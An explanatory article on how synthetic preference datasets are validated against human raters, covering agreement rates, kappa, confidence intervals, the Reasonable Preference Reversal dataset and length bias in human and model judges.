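# How synthetic preference datasets are checked against human raters, and what the agreement rates show

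## What a human check of a synthetic preference dataset measures

A synthetic preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking one response as better. A language model wrote the responses, assigned the labels, or did both. Developers use these datasets to train and test the systems that steer language models toward answers people like. They can build a dataset without anyone reading the pairs, so they often ask a few people to judge a sample afterwards and report how often those people picked the response labelled as better.

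### One pair, from prompt to label

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), gives a simple example. The prompt is "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." A model answers the full prompt with a passage that begins "the ocean covers most of our planet". The model then answers again with the lowercase instruction removed, and gives much the same description with ordinary capitals. The dataset stores both responses under the full prompt, and a few lines of code that look for capital letters mark the lowercase one as better. The better response is usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected", terms that *RewardBench 2* (2025) also uses.

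Code cannot check most of what people want from a response, so the label usually comes from another model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a small model write conversations and answer the last turn twice under different random seeds. Filters for length and repetition removed about half of the raw generations. A larger model then compared the two answers in each remaining pair 32 times in shuffled order. The majority vote became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs with tied votes. This left about 105,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Each cost roughly one cent, while the researchers put the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30.

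A label can also come from the way the pair was built. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) built pairs from transcripts of customer-service agents, which are language models that talk to a customer and operate software on the customer's behalf. They instructed an agent to behave well, passably or badly on some criterion, such as friendliness, and labelled the transcript with the better instruction as the better one. Because agents do not always behave as instructed, two other models judged each pair without seeing the instructions, and the pair was discarded if either disagreed with the label. Of the 1,125 pairs generated at the first attempt, 770 were kept.

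### Why a wrong label costs more in a test

One use of these pairs is to train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which turns comparisons into scores. If r is the score, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores give 50% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the responses with the favourable label get high probabilities, and developers then train a language model to write responses that score well. The other use is testing. A benchmark of preference pairs measures how often a reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, gives the higher score to the response that the dataset label favours.

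Reward models can be trained on data with many wrong labels, because random errors largely cancel out over many examples. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% random label noise stayed competitive with models trained on clean labels. However, the reward model in *Aligning to Illusions* relied more on length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half.

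Label errors don't average out in a test as they can in training. Land and Bikel (2026) argue in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that pairs with no clear best response may still be usable for training but are poor test items, because the benchmark treats each label as the truth. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 1 − e. If the label errors are also independent of the models' mistakes, the gap between any two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong in this way, models that are actually right on 95% and 90% of pairs score 86% and 82%.

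Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because they raise the score of a model that makes the same errors. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items whose labels stronger models were more likely to reject than weaker ones. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model near the top of a public leaderboard, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference pairs, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel treat this as a reason to check the model's training data for benchmark items, but not as proof that it contains them.

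### The steps of a check

A human check has few parts, but each involves a decision that can change the final number. The check by Chang and colleagues included all of these parts.

They began by drawing 150 pairs from the first round of generation, before any filtering, spread across their three criteria and four kinds of customer service. This let them measure label quality with and without the filters. However, 230 of the 1,000 pairs in the final dataset came from later retries on cases that the filters had at first rejected, and the raters saw none of those.

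The raters were three software engineers and three computer science researchers, all employees or interns at the authors' company. They worked in two panels of three, and each rater judged 75 pairs. Their instructions defined the criterion narrowly. For friendliness, they were to judge "the manner, not whether the request was resolved". By contrast, in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students to judge "quality" and deliberately left it undefined so that personal interpretations would show.

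Two precautions make a check blind. Chang's raters saw neither the instructions behind the transcripts nor the filters' verdicts, so they could not simply copy a label. The two transcripts appeared in random order, so a habit of picking the left one could not raise or lower agreement. Raters had to choose one transcript and say whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Many checks also allow a tie, which changes what the agreement percentage means.

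Finally, Chang and colleagues compared each panel's majority choice with the dataset label. The two matched on 73.3% of the 150 pairs, and on 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed both filters. Nearly all of the gain came from the first filter, which removed 36 pairs. The majority had agreed with the label on only 14 of those. The second filter removed ten more pairs, including eight where the majority had agreed with the label.

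A human check may not cover the labels in the training dataset. Banerjee and colleagues also report a human comparison, in which two of the authors judged 50 pairs for each of two tasks, but it tested the model that scored the final experiments. A different model had labelled the 105,000 training pairs, so the human judgements are not direct evidence about those labels.

### From raw agreement to kappa

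Raw agreement is the number of pairs on which the rater's choice matches the dataset label, divided by the number of pairs judged. Its weakness is that a rater who tossed a coin would reach 50%. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, rescales agreement so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is raw agreement and c is chance agreement, the rate at which the choices would match if the rater kept the same overall habits but paid no attention to the pair. Suppose that the rater picks the left-hand response on a share a of the pairs, and that the response favoured by the dataset label sits on the left on a share b. Then

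c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Random order makes b one half, and c becomes a/2 + (1 − a)/2, which is one half whatever the rater's habits are. Putting c = ½ into the formula for kappa gives

κ = 2p − 1

Raw agreement of 95% is therefore a kappa of 0.90, and 80% is a kappa of 0.60. In a blind check with a forced choice between two responses, kappa gives the same information as the percentage, on a scale where anything short of full agreement scores lower.

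The 2p − 1 shortcut fails when one outcome is much more common than the other. Banerjee and colleagues had two models judge the same chatbot replies, and the models agreed on 84% of them with a kappa of 0.44, where 2p − 1 would give 0.68. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.7, which would be expected if one side (for example, the newly trained model against a fixed reference answer) won most of the comparisons. An analyst can also cause this problem by accident, by coding the choices as "chosen" and "rejected" instead of "left" and "right". The dataset label then never varies, so chance agreement equals raw agreement and kappa is 0, even for a rater who matched 95% of the labels.

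The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. When Dsouza and Kovatchev let raters answer "no preference", two raters gave the same answer on 59% of 720 pairs. The figure rises to 81% if a pair also counts as a match whenever at least one of the two had no preference.

Some papers report Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the same idea to any number of raters, missing judgements and graded scales. Some report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement so that the coefficient doesn't drop sharply when nearly all judgements fall into one category. For evenly balanced two-way choices, both are close to 2p − 1. Chang and colleagues report alphas of 0.468 and 0.694 for agreement rates of 73.3% and 84.6%, where 2p − 1 gives 0.466 and 0.692. No coefficient corrects for a small sample, so a small study also needs a confidence interval.

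### Three claims in one percentage

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), senior PhD students judged 50 tasks from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. Each task got three judgements, and the majority decided. Agreement was 98%, which the paper describes as "establishing the quality of RewardBench". Such a statement can mean that raters are consistent with each other, that the labels are right, and that the benchmark measures the quality it is supposed to measure, but any of these can be true while another is false.

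Rater consistency measures whether different people choose the same response when given the same pair. It can be high because raters share a weakness. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and two raters who both do this will agree with each other. The effect is stronger among models. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared six models and three PhD students on 300 pairs of Chinese responses. The models matched each other on roughly 90% to 96% of pairs, but matched the students on 74% to 90%.

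Checking whether the labels are right measures item validity, which requires that each pair be well posed and that its label mark the better response. Land and Bikel give an example of each kind of failure. One benchmark pair is about business etiquette in Japan, and its label wrongly favors a response stating that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. In another pair, the prompt is "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" Both responses refuse on the ground that they cannot encourage violence, so neither can be correctly labeled as better.

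Labels made by code can also be wrong. In the part of *RewardBench 2* that tests precise instruction-following, a program checks a constraint, as in the lowercase example, and Land and Bikel flagged 21% of the items. They name format checkers as one cause of error, because a response can satisfy the letter of the constraint while the rejected one serves the prompt better. Their method also flagged 32% of the pairs in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, even though people had verified them. Many pairs in that benchmark set a deliberately terse correct response against a detailed one with a planted error, and the terseness can outweigh the error. These percentages are not error rates, since a flag only marks an item for review. Across all the benchmarks, a strong model that weighed the arguments for and against each label judged 81% of the flagged items to be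 mislabelled or a matter of taste.

The 98% is hard to reconcile with the same audit, which flagged 13% of RewardBench's ordinary chat items and 10% of its hard ones. The 50 tasks came from those that the ten best models in the study most often got wrong, where wrong labels should be especially common. Those models may have failed mostly on difficult items with correct labels, but 50 tasks are too few to tell.

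A benchmark is valid if scores on the whole set support the conclusions people draw about models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics section, the chosen responses put the final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. Even if every label were correct, a reward model could score well by recognising the box. Raters who checked those pairs would agree with the labels every time, but they could not detect the pattern by judging each pair separately. Some of the hard chat labels also came from GPT-4, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

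Even a benchmark without such giveaways only indirectly measures what developers care about, which is the quality of the language model that comes out of training. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since sorting pairs correctly is only loosely tied to that quality.

### How often people agree with each other

An agreement rate between raters and labels means little without knowing how often two raters agree with each other. On open-ended pairs, where no fact or test determines which response is better, two raters usually agree between 63% and 80% of the time. The 63% figure comes from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, and Banerjee and colleagues still use it as a reference point. Jin and colleagues give 60% to 75% as the common range in earlier work. Recent checks have found similar rates.

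| Check | Raters | Material | Human-human agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2 authors | 50 pairs of chatbot replies | 80% | 0.58 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2 authors | 50 pairs of summaries | 60% | 0.21 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 PhD students | 300 pairs in Chinese, ties allowed | 77% to 80% | not given |
| Chang and colleagues | 6 engineers and researchers | 150 pairs of agent transcripts | 68% on average | 0.35 |
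| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 graduate students | 720 pairs, "no preference" allowed | 59%, or 81% counting "no preference" as a match | 0.40 |

Within the panels of Chang and colleagues, agreement between two raters ranged from 56%, barely better than tossing a coin, to 81%. It also depended on how clear the difference between the responses was. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three raters felt certain and 0.270 on the rest. Individual raters were not very consistent either. Students in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev judged the same material twice, once by scoring each response separately and once by choosing between the two. A student's scores implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time.

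Some low agreement rates look better when compared with how often people agree with each other. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the original human votes on 68% of pairs from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. That is about as often as one person's vote would match another's. The labels in the dataset of Jin and colleagues came from GPT-4, which agreed with the three students on 79%, 84% and 89% of pairs, at least as well as the students agreed among themselves. A majority vote raises agreement further because it evens out individual mistakes. This partly explains why Chang's panels matched the filtered labels on 84.6% of pairs when their members matched each other on only 68%.

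On ordinary open-ended pairs, a single rater who matches the labels 70% to 80% of the time agrees with them about as often as with another person. A rate of 95% or more is well above how often people agree with each other on such pairs. Either the two responses differ much more clearly than chatbot replies usually do, or the way the check was run influenced raters toward the label.

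## Two hundred blind judgements by the authors of the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset

Pitis and colleagues released the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, or RPR, in 2024. They judged 100 pairs from each of its two versions without seeing the dataset labels, and their choices matched the labels on 97 pairs in one version and 95 in the other. Two people judging ordinary chatbot replies agree far less often. Much of the difference is probably because every RPR pair includes a statement of what the user cares about, so the raters did not have to decide for themselves what "better" meant.

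### One prompt, two winners

Many prompts leave out what would make a response good. Someone who asks for an essay may want facts for a school project or jokes for a party, and two raters who imagine different users will pick different responses. Pitis and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models use this information when it is supplied. To test this, they needed pairs of responses where the added information determines which one is better.

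Each RPR item has one prompt, two responses and two criteria. One response should be better under the first criterion and the other under the second, so each item supplies two preference pairs with the same prompt and responses but opposite labels.

In the paper's example, a user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other for discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. One response mentions vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The other discusses sales, menus and supply chains. A rater would find little to choose between them without a criterion, but can choose in seconds after reading one.

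The user asked for an essay, but each response is a single paragraph describing what "this essay" will cover. A rater with no criterion might reject both for that reason, while a rater applying the nutrition criterion can overlook the problem and still match the label. Agreement on this pair shows that the label follows the criterion, but not that the winning response is good.

The second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario, a short description of the user's situation. In the pizza example, one student is finishing a project for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business studies competition. The rater has to work out from the description what the student would want.

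### How GPT-4 Turbo wrote and filtered the pairs

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the two responses and the two criteria for each prompt. The criteria came from 40 categories, ranging from "Factual Accuracy" to "Humor and Entertainment Value".

GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed the proposals. Its prompt included a warning that most were invalid and an instruction to reject an item when in doubt. An item passed only if its prompt was realistic and made sense by itself, and if reasonable people would call both responses high quality. Each response also had to be "clearly preferred" under its own criterion, and both criteria had to be ones that a fair number of people would really adopt. About 32,000 items passed.

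Next, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a scenario for each criterion, under instructions not to state the criterion itself. It drafted, criticised and revised each scenario. In a further round of filtering, it judged whether the scenario was realistic and whether the intended response clearly suited it better. If either half of an item failed, the researchers threw out the whole item. This left 11,167 items, about a third of the 32,000, and the researchers set aside 1,000 for testing.

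Both filtering prompts specified which response should win, so the model only had to confirm each choice, which is easier than choosing blind.

### The check and its error bars

Pitis and colleagues describe their human check in four sentences of an appendix. They drew a different random set of prompts for each version of the dataset, and randomised the order of the responses and which of the two criteria or scenarios the rater saw. The two rates correspond to kappas of 0.94 and 0.90. The researchers do not report how many of them took part or whether any two judged the same pair, so these figures cannot be compared with agreement between humans.

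They do give 95% confidence intervals, of 0.937 to 1 for the criteria and 0.907 to 0.993 for the scenarios. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method designed to capture the true value in 95% of samples. The true value here is the agreement rate the same raters would reach if they judged the entire dataset. Most benchmark papers don't report such intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

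The published numbers match the textbook method, which assumes that sample results scatter around the truth in a symmetrical bell curve. If p is the observed agreement and n the number of pairs, the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the criteria, this gives 0.97 ± 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or 0.97 ± 0.033. The upper end is 1.003, but a proportion can't exceed 1, so the published interval stops there. For the scenarios, the margin is 0.043, which gives an interval of 0.907 to 0.993.

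Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the textbook interval runs past 100% whenever the share of disagreements is below 1 / (1 + n/1.96²), which is 3.7% for n = 100 pairs. This happens for the criteria version, which has 3% disagreement, but not for the scenarios version, which has 5%.

Cutting the interval off at 1 doesn't fix a more serious problem. The formula estimates uncertainty from the sample, so a sample with few disagreements makes the uncertainty look small. If the raters had matched all 100 labels, the margin would have been zero. If the true rate is 97%, about one sample in five would contain at most one disagreement, and the whole interval would then lie above 97%. The interval would also miss 97% in the rare samples with nine or more disagreements, so the supposed 95% interval captures the true rate only 80% of the time.

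The failure is milder away from the extremes. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of 100-question evaluations, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the textbook interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of them. Statisticians have long known about the problem. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the interval's behaviour "chaotic" and warned that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use "cannot be trusted".

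For small samples, both papers recommend a method that Wilson published in 1927, among other options. An analyst takes each possible true rate in turn and checks whether the observed result would be surprising if that rate were correct. The interval consists of all the rates that pass. The uncertainty now depends on the possible true rate instead of the observed one, so it can't shrink to nothing just because a sample happened to contain no disagreements. With z = 1.96, the interval is

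(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of Wilson's interval is roughly the agreement rate the raters would have had if they had judged four extra pairs and matched the label on two of them. When the true rate is 97%, Wilson's interval for 100 pairs contains it about 97% of the time.

| Version | Labels matched | Published interval | Wilson interval | Disputed labels per 1,000 judgements |
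|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97 of 100 | 93.7% to 100% | 91.5% to 99.0% | 10 to 85 |
| Scenarios | 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 22 to 112 |
| Both together | 192 of 200 | not given | 92.3% to 98.0% | 20 to 77 |

For the criteria version, the published interval implies between 0 and 63 disputed labels per 1,000 judgements. Zero can't be right, because the raters disputed three. The Wilson interval gives 10 to 85, which is wide enough to matter for a test set. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect judge would score between 91.5% and 99.0%, and differences among the best models would mean very little. A disputed label can still be correct, though, since the rater may have misread something.

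The two-point gap between the versions is too small to interpret. The raters would have had to judge about 1,100 pairs to estimate a rate of about 97% to within one percentage point.

### What balancing the pairs achieves

In many preference datasets the better response is also the longer one, so a reward model can score well just by favouring length. The design of RPR prevents this. If the nutrition response is longer, for example, picking the longer response is right under the nutrition criterion and wrong under the economic one. When both halves of every item count, any rule that ignores the criterion scores exactly 50%, whether it relies on length, formatting, tone or general polish. Pitis and colleagues therefore did not have to rely on an instruction to ignore length.

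Their results for models fit this reasoning. Nine models scored between 49.4% and 52.3% without the criterion, and between 67.9% and 98.5% with it. The scores without it are not exactly 50%, probably because the researchers tested each item under only one of its criteria, chosen at random.

Preference Bench, an earlier dataset that also attaches a criterion to each pair, is not balanced, so a model could score highly on it just by judging which response is better in general. Models scored between 80% and 95% without seeing the criterion, and adding it never changed a score by more than 2.2 points.

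Balancing does not remove shortcuts that use the criterion, the most obvious of which is word overlap. In the pizza example, "economic" appears in the economic criterion and twice in the matching response, but nowhere in the other response. "Nutritional" links the other criterion to its response in the same way. A program that counted shared words would get both halves of the item right without evaluating the quality of the essays.

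The criterion can also reintroduce length as a clue to the preferred response. The 40 categories include "Clarity and Conciseness" and "Detail and Elaboration", and a rule that picks the shorter response for the first and the longer response for the second would probably do well on those pairs. Length is arguably fair to consider there, but a model could get the pairs right without checking whether the short response was clear or the long one informative.

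The scenarios should have reduced word overlap, because GPT-4 Turbo was not supposed to state the criterion in them. It came close to stating it in the pizza example, where the nutrition student wants an argument backed by "credible nutritional information and historical context". Still, all nine models scored lower on the scenarios than on the criteria. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 90.1% to 74.8%, while the human raters dropped by only two points. The models may have relied on shared words, or they may be worse than people at inferring what a student needs from a description. A baseline that only counted shared words would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

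### Selecting pairs that people will agree on

The high agreement was partly deliberate. Pitis and colleagues write that they designed the generation prompts to maximise human agreement and avoid ambiguous pairs, "at the cost of making it rather 'easy'" to judge the responses once the criterion is known. This is a sensible trade-off for a test set.

The 97% is a limited measure of GPT-4 Turbo as a labeller, because the raters only saw items that had passed every filter, and each filter required a clear winner. Chang and colleagues could measure how much their filters raised agreement, because their raters had judged pairs from before the filtering. Pitis and colleagues did not report agreement on rejected items, so their figures can't show how often GPT-4 Turbo got a pair right before filtering.

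Multifaceted Bench, which another group released at about the same time, gives a rough idea of what balanced pairs look like without this selection. Each prompt comes with different sets of instructions about what the user wants, and Pitis and colleagues built pairs from the responses to them. Models scored between 50% and 57% without the instructions and between 56% and 79% with them, which is still well below their scores on the RPR criteria. Pitis and colleagues suggest this may be because the responses weren't written for such comparisons. They report no human check of these pairs, so wrong labels could be another reason.

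The human check also doesn't cover labels that the researchers added to the same responses afterwards. They had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test set from the point of view of five imaginary users, one of whom preferred storytelling to plain facts. The researchers report no human agreement figure for these labels, so there is no evidence that the 97% applies to them. The labels also seem less reliable. When GPT-4 Turbo later scored the responses one at a time for the same five users, its scores matched its earlier labels only 74% of the time on average, though some of the mismatch arose because the researchers broke tied scores at random.

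### A model that scored higher than the raters

Pitis and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on about 20,000 RPR pairs and 13,333 pairs from a general preference dataset. Its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% on the criteria version and from 74.9% to 96.2% on the scenarios. Both results are higher than the raters' 97% and 95%, but they don't by themselves show that the model judges these pairs better than people do.

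The figures can't support that conclusion. The raters' true rate on the criteria version could be anywhere from 91.5% to 99.0%, a range that includes the model's score. The comparison is also unfair to the raters, because both they and the model are scored against GPT-4 Turbo's labels. The model was trained on thousands of those labels and could learn to reproduce their patterns, including the mistakes. When a label is wrong, this scoring rewards the model for repeating the mistake and penalises a rater who notices it.

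The two percentages also don't determine how often the model would agree with the raters. Suppose the raters reject 3% of the labels and the model rejects 1.5%. If the raters also reject every label the model rejects, they disagree with the model on 1.5% of pairs. If they reject entirely different labels, they disagree on 4.5%. The model's agreement with the raters could therefore be anywhere from 95.5% to 98.5%, even before accounting for sampling error.

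To narrow this down, the researchers would need the model's choices on the same pairs that people judged. Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human judgements to correct results that rest on machine judgements. For RPR, an analyst would start with the model's score against the dataset labels on the full test set. On the pairs that people had judged, the analyst would then subtract the model's score against the labels from its score against the raters, and add the result to the full score. Arawjo extends the method, which other researchers devised, to more of the tests that people run on scores from language-model judges, and warns against skipping the correction even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one demonstration, a judge that had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters still produced a false finding that looked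 highly significant.

Other results suggest that the 98.5% partly reflects how easy the pairs are to learn. After similar training, a reward model with only two billion parameters scored 96.8% on the criteria version, up from 76.1%. Perhaps the pairs are easy, or GPT-4 Turbo's way of writing to a criterion leaves patterns that a model can pick up. Either seems more likely than such a small model judging responses as well as a careful person.

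The training did generalise for the larger model, whose accuracy on Multifaceted Bench, a test built by other people, rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. But it did poorly on a more unusual test. The researchers took real votes from the Arena website and added a criterion that favoured poor responses, so a model that applied it would mostly pick the response the voter had rejected. The tuned model still picked the voter's favourite 51.8% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did so only 39.3% of the time, although it had scored eight points lower on the RPR criteria.

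### Authors as raters

It makes sense for authors to do the judging because they understand the criteria, have a reason to read carefully, and don't need to be recruited or paid. Careful reading matters a lot on pairs this clear. A rater who got tired and guessed on one pair in ten would lose about five points of agreement, which is more than the total disagreement on the criteria version.

Authors may want the agreement rate to be high. Blinding deals with the crudest form of this bias, but the authors still knew that GPT-4 Turbo had written one response to suit each criterion. They could therefore look for the response that was *meant* to win instead of the one that met the criterion better. Both approaches lead to the same choice in the pizza example, but they lead to different choices when the intended response meets its criterion poorly, and a check should catch those labels. An outsider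 might pick the other response, while an author who recognised the intention would match the label.

Still, this probably doesn't explain most of the result. Authors don't always agree so well, even with each other. The two who judged summaries for Banerjee and colleagues chose the same one only 60% of the time. And if outsiders would have rejected five of the labels that the RPR authors accepted on the criteria version, agreement would fall from 97% to 92%. That would still be strong evidence that the labels usually follow the criteria, though it would no longer support the paper's claim of at least 95%.

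Both the published intervals and Wilson's describe how much the result might change if the same people judged different pairs. They don't allow for this kind of bias, or for the chance that other people would judge the same pairs differently. To measure that, a second panel of outsiders would have to judge the same 200 pairs without knowing how GPT-4 Turbo had written them.

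## Telling raters to ignore length and style

Pitis and colleagues balanced their pairs so that length alone could not predict the label. Many preference datasets are not balanced this way, and some researchers instead tell raters to disregard length, formatting or tone. If the raters follow the instruction, their agreement with the labels is evidence that the labels hold when length is set aside. However, the better response may still be the longer one in most of the dataset's pairs, so a model could still score well by favouring length.

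### How much length sways people and models

People tend to rate longer answers higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people asked up to four chatbots the same question and rated each answer. The 1,396 participants had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Chen and colleagues computed simple measures of those qualities from the text of 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as those measures were.

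Model judges also favor longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared people and model judges on answers in several languages. Both picked the longer answer slightly more often than chance, and people did so slightly more than the models. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the models picked the longer one about 60% of the time.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 favoured longer responses more than people did. They had GPT-4 judge conversations that people had already labelled for Anthropic. It usually agreed with the human choice when people had preferred the longer response, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one.

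Longer answers often contain more, so none of this shows that length itself causes the preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by padding some answers without improving them and cutting others short. Three of the five models tested preferred the padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The same three picked the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so their choices depended on content as well as length. A Claude model leaned slightly against padding, at −0.12, and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

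Another way to hold quality constant is to use pairs that people rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken answers and found that every audio model it tested tended to pick the longer one. The bias had little effect on how the models ranked the chatbots, partly because ties made up only about a fifth of the data.

Length is seldom the only influence on preferences, though. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied the same Anthropic data and found that single features such as length had weak effects. But when they gave reward models four such features together (length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt), the best model scored 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No model had reached 0.74 from the text alone.

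### What the instructions tell raters

Instructions to ignore length are easiest to find in the prompts that researchers write for model judges. A common prompt, used in *RubricBench* (2026), includes the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) uses a version that also lists "depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors to consider. A judge that rewards detail will often favour the longer response. The prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026) is more careful because it limits the judge to a single dimension and includes the rule that "length or formatting are not evidence unless this dimension itself concerns them".

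Published instructions for human raters seem to mention length less often. Researchers more commonly tell raters what to judge and expect them to ignore everything else. Chang and colleagues, for example, had their six raters judge each pair of customer-service transcripts on a single criterion. What counts as a surface factor depends on that criterion, since a warm tone is irrelevant to whether the agent solved the customer's problem but is most of what makes an agent friendly.

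Even when raters ignore length, it can correlate with the criterion they judge. To illustrate how they steered the agent, Chang and colleagues describe a "bad" instruction to be cold and concise and a "good" one to be warm and comforting. The friendlier transcript would then tend to be longer. Even if raters judged only friendliness and agreed with the label, a model could match it by counting words. The filters might also miss this because they were small language models, and Chang and colleagues cite evidence that length and an assertive tone sway small models more easily than large ones.

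Some researchers have raters score substance and style separately. Each generated response in *EVALUESTEER* (2025) expresses a particular value in a particular style. Three in-house annotators scored 200 of these responses on how well they represented the value and how well they showed the style. Agreement was 84.4% on value and 98.8% on style. However, 98.6% of all scores were favourable, which left little room for disagreement, and the annotators weren't choosing between two responses.

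In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences by asking annotators separate questions comparing two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Annotators were told to answer each question without considering their answers to the others, but the researchers did not test whether they managed this.

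The most explicit instruction about presentation comes from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), a project in which experts on Islamic thought wrote and selected training examples. Three senior experts then compared the answers of models trained with and without those examples. Their spreadsheet showed headings, bullet points and bold text as raw symbols, and under the guidelines these "should not influence your assessment". The comparison is not direct evidence about synthetic labels, because it tested trained models and people had written most of the preferred responses, but it is still useful because the researchers also measured length.

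| Check | Instruction | Raters | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Judge each pair on one criterion | 6 annotators | 150 pairs of transcripts | Majority matched 73.3% of labels before filtering, 84.6% after |
| *EVALUESTEER* | Score value and style separately | 3 in-house annotators | 200 generated responses | 84.4% on value, 98.8% on style |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Judge each of five criteria independently | 15 native English speakers | 1,242 pairs | Not given |
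| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | Disregard formatting | 3 senior experts | 450 comparisons of trained models | Kappa of 0.14 among the experts |

### Whether people can comply

No published study appears to have told a random subset of raters to ignore length and told the rest nothing about it. The evidence comes from studies that changed something related, such as the wording, the criteria or how raters received the responses.

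Rewriting the instructions given to raters can raise agreement. Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts to compare answers to questions about images, and revised the instructions over several pilot rounds, mainly to direct the experts to major errors and omissions and away from debatable details, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. The share of responses on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, though some of the increase may have come from the same people improving with practice. The new instructions could also have made length matter more, because they told the experts to mark down overly generic answers, which are often short.

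Some evidence suggests that people can judge criteria separately. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), five annotators scored 5,660 responses from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The rejected responses did about as well as the chosen ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but much worse on the user's personal requirements. Chen and colleagues cite research going back to 1920 on raters' tendency to let a single overall impression drive every score. If that had happened here, the rejected responses should have scored lower on the general qualities too. However, the benchmark's developers designed the pairs to differ only in how well they met the personal requirements, and reworked 156 of the 2,830 pairs after the first round of annotation. Ordinary pairs, where several qualities vary at once, are probably harder to judge one criterion at a time.

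Style may affect ratings again when raters are asked a broad question. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read notes that a human annotator and an AI system had written about ableist wording. They rated the two sets about equally sentence by sentence, but when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% the human's. The researchers attributed this preference to style and structure. The result fits the idea that narrow questions keep style from affecting ratings, but participants agreed strongly with both annotators on the individual sentences, so those ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference.

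Raters agree more on some narrow questions than on others. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), agreement was 0.78 on which text better answered the prompt and 0.64 on which better matched a writer's style. The question can also change which pairs are difficult. When the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged the same responses in two formats, only about a quarter of the pairs that sharply divided them in one format did so in the other. Agreement under an instruction to ignore length may therefore be a poor guide to agreement without it.

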